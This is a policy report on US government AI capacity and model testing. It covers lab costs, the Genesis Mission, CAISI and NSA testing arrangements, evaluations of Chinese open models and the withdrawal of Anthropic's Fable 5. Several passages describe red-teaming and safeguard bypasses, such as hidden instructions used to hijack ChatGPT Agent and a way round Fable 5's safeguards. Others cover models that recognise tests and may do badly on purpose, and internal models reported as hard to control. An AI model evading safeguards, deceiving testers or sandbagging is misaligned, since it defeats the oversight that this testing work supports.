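The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of the Center, with 80–150 technical staff. IFP's figure of $84 million a year for a fully equipped Center falls within the Federation's range for running costs. Even at the top of the Federation's ranges for set-up and running costs, set-up and the first year would together cost $430 million, or about 0.04% of annual US defence spending.

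Chips would take up little of the budget. The Federation cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1. Renting 512 chips for a year at $4 an hour each would cost about $18 million.

Security would be harder, because some tests require the model's weights and the laboratory would have to keep a copy that foreign spies would want to steal. It might also hold secret data on nuclear weapons, to check whether a model contains too much information about them. The Federation wants a core facility that has no connection to outside networks and can withstand attacks by foreign governments. It cites researchers who think no existing data centre or AI company is that secure.

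The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests having a contractor run a laboratory for the Commerce Department, which would avoid federal pay limits. A prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the Federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That budget is probably too low for an AI laboratory, because it equals about $186,000 per employee, and IFP puts the cost of one AI expert at $350,000.

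### Computing for researchers

The National AI Research Resource gives academics and teachers access to computing power, data and AI models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and has since supported over 800 research projects with help from more than 25 private partners, according to the National Science Foundation. In one project, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette studied the security problems that AI coding assistants create.

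*Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a CNAS finding that the private sector invests roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar allocated to the resource. At that ratio, the $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026 would correspond to about $32 million of public money. But the ratio leaves out the computing power that companies donate and the Energy Department's supercomputers. Frazier and Rozenshtein think matching private investment is unnecessary, though they say the resource meets only a fraction of demand.

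In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which will lead the centre. The award pays for operations but not computers (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*), so the service will still rely on machines provided by companies and other agencies. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version of the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

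Officials would benefit only indirectly, by reading what the researchers publish or hiring them later.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the government's largest effort to build its own AI. The Energy Department leads it and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* lists 26 goals, including faster progress on fusion power and cheaper nuclear clean-up. Many of them need specialised models because general-purpose ones are not enough.

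In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced $320 million for the Genesis Mission. Zhang (2025) reports that this included $30 million for a group led by Argonne National Laboratory to build scientific models, and $40 million for a shared cloud platform. In October 2026 the department awarded another $159 million to 12 projects, an average of about $13 million each, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026). One team will simulate an experimental fusion device, and another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. None of the projects the announcement describes is a general-purpose model like ChatGPT.

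It is hard to say how much of the money is new. Lockwood says the mission launched with no additional funding and that the department relabelled existing programmes. For example, the $320 million included $79 million for an older scientific computing programme and $16 million for a fusion facility. IFP agrees that most of the funding comes from the department's regular budget, but also counts $265 million that Congress provided for AI work in a 2025 law.

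In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for Genesis from over 15 agencies, including NASA and the National Science Foundation, but total federal science funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

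The administration also asked Congress for $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new Energy Department office that would oversee Genesis and support its supercomputers. The money would come from funds already set aside for hydrogen projects, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (House Science Committee, 2026) shows that the House spending bill gave the office nothing. Gil told Axios that Genesis will last only if Congress spends more on research and writes the mission into law.

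### How much Genesis depends on companies

By October 2026, 11 companies had promised Genesis $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, twice what the administration had requested for the new office. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Credits may cost the companies much less than their stated value, so the total probably overstates what the companies are giving up.

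The department also required large teams applying to its main funding round to include a private partner. Wilkinson reports that more companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profits took part in the first 278 awards.

These partnerships should teach government scientists a lot about how companies use AI. In return, IFP says, the companies get access to the department's data, expertise and facilities. That access gives the department something to bargain with, but it is in a weak position to make demands of companies that donate the computing its projects run on.

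IFP thinks the government contributes most where it has something companies lack, such as scientific instruments, unusual data or classified work. Brookhaven National Laboratory, for instance, started the collection of protein structures that Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, its Nobel Prize-winning model. Companies already lead in building scientific models, so IFP wants the department to be selective about funding new ones.

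### The public share of AI computing

The Energy Department ran the world's three fastest supercomputers on the November 2025 TOP500 list, according to the House Science Committee. IFP says China has since taken the lead in conventional supercomputing. But the list ranks machines by their speed at the precise arithmetic that scientific simulations need, and AI companies rarely enter their largest clusters.

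Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers, up from about 40% in 2019. That leaves about a fifth for governments and universities. The American public share may well have fallen since, given how much companies have spent on data centres.

The department is trying to catch up by working with companies. Lockwood lists Lux, with about 10,000 AMD chips, as planned for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Argonne is due to get Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Solstice, with 100,000, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers*. In summer 2026, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page still described both as in the early stages of development. Solstice would have half as many chips as xAI's Colossus cluster already had running in 2025,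 though each chip would be faster than most in Colossus.

### The price of one training run

A state-run developer might train a model using 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), a scale at which some reporting rules apply. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can sustain about 4×10¹⁴ operations a second in training, roughly 40% of its top speed.

10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

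At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million.

Nvidia's newer B200 chip has a top speed of about 2.25×10¹⁵ operations a second in the same number format. At 40% of that speed, the run would take about 31 million chip-hours. If a B200 rents for $3–5 an hour, the run would cost between $93 million and $154 million. The newer chip takes less than half the time but costs more to rent, so the total cost hardly changes.

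If Solstice's chips perform about as well as the B200, the whole machine could finish the run in about 13 days. Equinox would need about four months. The government will therefore soon have enough computing power to train a very large model, if it is willing to make other scientists wait.

A developer has to pay for much more than the final run. Its researchers test ideas on smaller models, and some large runs fail. If this work used five times as much computing as the final run, which is only a guess, the computing bill would rise to about $840 million. A staff of 1,000 earning $500,000 each, about the median for software engineers at AI companies, would add $500 million a year. The total would be more than $1.3 billion before the developer bought any data or served any users. The developer would also need a better model soon afterwards to keep up.

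Congress could afford the programme, since it would cost little more than 0.1% of annual defence spending. As Lockwood warns, recruiting the 1,000 people would be harder than paying for the chips.

### How likely is a government-led project?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a 2025 workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They assumed that by 2035 someone in the United States would develop the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. On average, they gave a 34% chance that the government would lead the project, meaning that it would decide when to start and stop training and would acquire the finished model.

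The participants were very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts put the chance of a government project at 40%, compared with 28% for the forecasters. Three hours of discussion changed few minds. There were only 11 participants, so the result is best read as a sign that informed people took the possibility seriously.

They thought the government would probably work through others if it did lead. They gave a 14% chance to a government-led consortium and 9% to a single private contractor, but only 4% to a government laboratory building the system itself. Genesis has followed a similar pattern so far, with companies supplying much of the computing and expertise.

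### What officials could learn only by building

Officials can do much of their testing, such as checking whether a model can plan a cyberattack, while the weights stay on the company's servers. They need the weights, and a secure place to keep them, only if they want to study the model's internal workings or retrain it.

Even a government with its own frontier model would have to ask companies about their plans and unreleased models. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest a quarterly survey of developers that would cover models they use only internally. The survey would rely on the Defense Production Act, so Congress would have to keep the relevant powers in force.

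Building a model is most useful for experiments on the training itself, such as comparing a model trained on suspect data with one trained without it. Researchers can often start with a small training run. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²³ operations would cost about $140,000, which a testing laboratory could easily afford.

Some behaviours may appear only in very large models, and comparing two models trained with 10²⁶ operations each would cost about $280 million in computing alone. A developer already training such a model would need to pay for only one extra run. For most questions of this kind, the government would spend less by paying a company for the extra run, and insisting on seeing the results, than by setting up its own frontier developer.

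## What government testing of models reveals

Government testers have found serious flaws that developers had missed in frontier AI products. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites on a person's behalf. Staff at the Center found two unknown security flaws in it and combined them with hidden instructions that hijack the model. In about half of their attempts, they could take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI described the episode that September and said it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

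The Center had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found the flaws after the release, so for a time customers used a product that an attacker could have hijacked. The finding was still useful because OpenAI runs the product on its own servers and could fix it for everyone at once.

OpenAI said UK AISI did different work, looking for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and sending the company more than a dozen reports. Anthropic said the same month that the two institutes had helped expose a weakness serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards. Both companies had chosen to cooperate and wanted credit for it, but they had little reason to invent flaws in their own products.

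### From agreement to report

Companies sign pre-release testing agreements voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024 and promised access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on May 5, 2026.

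The Center had been testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's products under Trump all along, as the ChatGPT Agent case shows, and the May agreements added three more large developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) nonetheless called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach of putting rapid innovation first.

The Commerce Department's announcement of the new agreements was gone from its website by May 11, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In early December, the announcement was also missing from NIST's list of the Center's notices.

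Once a company has signed an agreement, it gives testers access to a model, usually by letting them send requests over the internet while the weights stay on its own servers. Under the May agreements, developers may also provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need these versions because when a model refuses to write an attack program, they can't tell whether it could have written one. They can also try the ordinary version to see how easily a user could get past its refusals.

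Some tests are long lists of questions with known answers. In others, the model works as an agent, using a computer for hours to break into a practice network or repair a program. Human experts also try to talk the model out of its refusals.

The testers then tell the company privately what they found. The company can retrain the model, add filters, limit who may use it or release it as planned. The Center cannot make the company delay the release, though other officials may act on the results.

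### The NSA's secret threshold

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second route for testing, through the National Security Agency. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until August 1 to set it up.

They had to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well AI models can hack, and choose a threshold on it. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training their models on the answers. But it also means companies can't tell for themselves whether their next model will pass, so the order lets them ask the government about models they are still building.

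The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the date when it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports, including Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, often describe this instead as 30 days before wider release. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the partners get the model early to strengthen their defences. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need such help. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before its wider release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

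All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless sees "significant institutional architecture" in it (*Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). A later administration that wanted compulsory testing would already have a benchmark, a threshold and a trained staff, which is roughly what David Sacks feared.

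The order does not name the Center. Its parent, NIST, has only a consulting role, and the Congressional Research Service does not list the Center among the agencies responsible for the benchmark. According to Gizmodo's summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, some officials thought the order gave a new group the work the Center was already doing.

The NSA's expertise in hacking makes it a natural choice, but the threshold applies only to cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. The Center can still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but its staff is much smaller.

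### A framework nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but the administration did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they disclosed very little. Around the start of November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite the administration's September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

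The government has a reason to keep the benchmark and the threshold secret, since an attacker could learn from them which abilities it fears most. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear, and that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how long reviews take, who sees a company's model, or whether officials treat rival developers alike.

The framework reportedly excludes open models, whose weights the developer publishes. Testing these models before release would be especially valuable because the developer cannot recall the weights afterward. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to send them to the NSA first. The agency can download those models once they are out. The exclusion matters more for American developers who publish weights, since they might have taken part.

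### What the Center found in GLM-5.2

The Center's work on open models is much easier to examine because it has published the results. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The Center's report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), is dated July 8, and NIST (2026) released it on July 17.

The testers downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on rented servers they controlled. They checked their setup by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two tests. They compared GLM-5.2 with several American models, which they accessed through the companies' online services. For the ability tests, they used versions of these models without the outer layer of safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

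The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in browser software into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real faults in software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
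| FrontierScience | Answer olympiad science questions | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve school competition maths | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

All four models score above 90% in maths and graduate-level science, so those tests no longer distinguish between them. The differences are much larger in hacking and on PortBench, a test the Center built and has kept private. Because its questions are private, developers cannot train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, as they can with a public test.

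Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did much worse than even the older Opus 4.6, which had scored 60% in the Center's previous evaluation. That evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, found that DeepSeek's model was eight months behind American models, although DeepSeek's own figures showed it to be about as good as American models released two months earlier. The Center had chosen its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

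### Turning scores into months

To estimate a lag, the Center borrows a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then finds the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fit all the results. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The Center converts ability into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In the DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 had 999 and DeepSeek V4 had 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 makes its odds of success about 14 times as high, so it would solve about 93% of tasks at the level where DeepSeek V4 solves half.

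The lag is measured by finding an older American model with about the same score. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, so it was about six months behind. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. UK AISI also found the two models similar on a narrower set of hacking tasks.

The method assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, which isn't quite true. A model can be very good at maths and poor at long programming jobs, and a single number doesn't show that difference. The number is still useful to officials because it gives them a rough idea of how long they have before anyone can download a model as capable as those only a few companies now control.

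### Safeguards and a few doubts about the numbers

The Center also tested which requests GLM-5.2 would refuse. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten long attack-development exercises that did not state a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so a confident wrong answer would score as badly as a dangerous one. Anyone running an open model can also remove its refusals, so the safeguard results show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 without removing them.

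The most encouraging results were on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read. None of the publicly known attacks that the Center tried worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks were more successful when an automated system tailored them to the model, though GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open models did, but not as long as the American models.

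Small choices by the testers can change a score. GLM-5.2's maths results were 5–10% lower without the instructions that Z.ai recommends. On ExploitBench, the model scored 21.4% in the report assessing it but 24% as a comparison model in another report a week later. Neither difference affects the conclusion that GLM-5.2 was well behind Mythos Preview. But if the NSA's threshold were 23% on a test like this one, the same model could pass or fail depending on who ran the test and how.

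### A week to test Kimi K3

That later report was a joint assessment by the Center and UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The two institutes published their findings on July 23 as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gave people a few days' warning before anyone could download the model.

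The institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the most reliable American models had done so six or seven times in earlier tests.

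One success in ten is worrying because an attacker can keep trying. But the practice network had no defenders, imposed no penalty for setting off alarms and contained a route its designers had deliberately included. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. They also capped how much text the model could process in each attempt, so a richer or more patient attacker might do better.

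Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The institutes did not name the American models. Six days earlier, the Center had named the American models it compared with GLM-5.2, and the best of them, Mythos Preview, had scored 57.2%. Either the later average included a model considerably better than Mythos Preview, or the testers had changed their set-up. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right, or which American company had the most capable hacking model that July.

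### What stopped in June 2026

These two assessments are hard to reconcile with reports that the Center publishes nothing. On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the June order. Gizmodo reported that the Center was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. In November the Associated Press went further, reporting in a story carried by ABC News that the Center "has stopped publishing its research".

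The Center's main publications since it became CAISI in June 2025 do not show a complete stop.

| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek models |
| November 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking |
| May 1, 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June 9, 2026 | (*Wall Street Journal* reports the pause) |
| July 17, 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| July 23, 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI |
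| After August 14, 2026 | Notice on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
| Autumn 2026 | Practices for handling incidents in training and testing |
| November 24, 2026 | Draft on measuring uplift |

The Center published no model evaluations for eleven weeks between May and July, but it had gone longer without one the previous winter. If the pause covered Chinese models at all, it was over by mid-July, when the GLM-5.2 assessment came out. A letter of protest from Senator Ted Budd may have helped end it. Budd sent the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on June 30, 17 days before the assessment, and praised the Center's work on Chinese models in particular. No official has publicly linked the letter to the assessment.

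Every model evaluation the Center has published since mid-2025 has been of a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. In late 2024, the Center's predecessor and UK AISI published joint reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. So the government had stopped publishing evaluations of American models well before June 2026. The pause may have blocked a report on Mythos or another American model, but it did not end a regular series of such reports.

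Officials would find Chinese models more convenient to write about because the reports don't offend any company whose cooperation the Center needs, and they show that American models are ahead. Confidentiality can also serve a good purpose, since OpenAI would have been much less willing to let outsiders attack ChatGPT Agent if they had published the flaws before it could fix them. But that only justifies a delay, and the Center could still publish its findings on American models once the companies had dealt with the flaws.

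The Center's November draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), deals with methods instead. Uplift is the extra help an AI model gives people. A typical uplift study gives one group a model and another group only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compares their results on the same task. This measures the danger more directly than testing the model's knowledge does, since a model may know a lot about biology without making a novice any more capable in a laboratory. Such studies take more time and money than automated tests, and a developer may have released another model before the results are ready.

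Some of the Center's work also reaches the public through partners. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### Models that stay inside the company

Pre-release testing may never reach a model that its developer keeps for internal use. The June order's 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so they never start for such a model. The company may ask the government about a model under development, but it doesn't have to.

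This gap is growing. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would also take the most capable models out of a testing system built around releases, while the companies' own staff kept using them.

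The agreements with the Center might cover some of these models, if a company chose to share them. Officials cannot ask for a model until they know it exists, and the company decides when to tell them.

### How the developer trained it

A tester with a finished model can measure what it does but learns little about how the developer made it. The Center showed that DeepSeek V4 did worse on private tests than on public ones, but could not tell from this whether DeepSeek had trained on the public questions or the model was better at the kind of task in the public tests. Testers also cannot easily find out which training method produced a jump in ability, and knowing this would help them predict the next jump.

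The government has better access to Chinese models than to American ones in one respect. The Center had GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers and could retrain the model, but for the same report it could only send requests to the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models can often recognize when they are being tested. A practice network may look too tidy, or a request may resemble a well-known exam question. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test would pass, then behave differently with real users.

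Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested early versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. According to Anthropic's safety report, Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour, but the model's output referred so often to the possibility of being tested that Apollo considered the results weak evidence either way.

Test recognition is a less serious problem for tests of ability. A model that completes a 32-step attack has shown that it can, whether or not it believed it was being tested. A poor score is less conclusive, because a model might do badly on purpose if it expected a good score to lead to restrictions. The Center's published assessments deal mainly with ability, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, so test recognition probably affects them less than it affects Apollo's work. But they also leave out the question Apollo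 was asking. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, does not test whether the model would deceive its users without being told to.

Testers can make their exercises more realistic, for instance by copying files and messages from an ordinary working day. They can also search the network for internal patterns that appear when the model treats its situation as a likely test, suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic has done this with its own models. An outside team would need the weights, or the company's help, to do the same.

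## Orders and requests that stopped or delayed model releases

In June 2026, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 off the market because of an order from the Commerce Department, and OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. The US government had not funded either of these frontier models.

### Fable 5's first three days

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody had objected.

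Some officials were already uneasy before Fable 5 came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites *Washington Post* reporting that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Even so, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release.

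Then researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

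The two sides give different accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

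Officials blame Anthropic for the export controls, saying it did not take the problem seriously. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports one complaint, that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

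### Why Americans lost access too

According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 inside the United States. But Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The same order would have done less damage to a developer that already checked its customers' passports, which could have kept selling to Americans.

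### What the Amazon report showed

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic says it then gave the same tasks to other models, and that less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It says every model it tested could also write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to hinder an attacker who had read Amazon's report.

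Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but many outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that it described ordinary defensive security work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions (Freifeld, 2026).

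Officials may have worried less about these flaws than about what else the safeguards might let through. Fable 5 had the same underlying hacking abilities as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. If researchers could get past part of those safeguards within days, a foreign intelligence service might get past the rest. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos.

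Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses before the release. The company also said no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

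Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests for whether to control a model. The first, which Anthropic wanted, is whether the model gives an adversary something it could not get elsewhere. The second is whether the model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The second test is easier to apply but would cover nearly every frontier model. The best argument for it is that a government cannot take back an ability that has already spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

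In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center.

The Center has not published an assessment of either model. Anthropic says the Center's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Center, the office Kessler pointed to, had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than the order suggests. But the Center may have reached that view only after June 12, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

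### Partial relief, then full release

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and Chris Fall, then head of the Center, took part in technical meetings. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse by the next day. They cite press accounts that officials were demanding safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Transformer reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

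On June 26 Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic said the listed organisations were American and operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original order, even though it had more safeguards. The government evidently cared about who used a model as well as what it would refuse to do.

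He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

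Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more coding requests that were harmless, which Anthropic redirected to the older Opus 4.8, so the product customers got back was slightly less useful. Officials had settled for a good fix to a known weakness, which was far short of safeguards nobody could bypass.

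Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant" amount of computing power for testing and research. Buchanan and Collins had hoped to get similar commitments from companies in return for electricity and visas. But Anthropic made these promises while its best models were under threat, and described them as partly a continuation of earlier work, so it is hard to say how much the order itself achieved.

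### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and "technology", which here means information needed to develop, produce or use something. The department normally publishes a list of the items it controls. A Biden-era rule would have added the weights of advanced AI models to that list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

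Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a regulation. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Those letters dealt with specific buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but this one covered foreigners everywhere.

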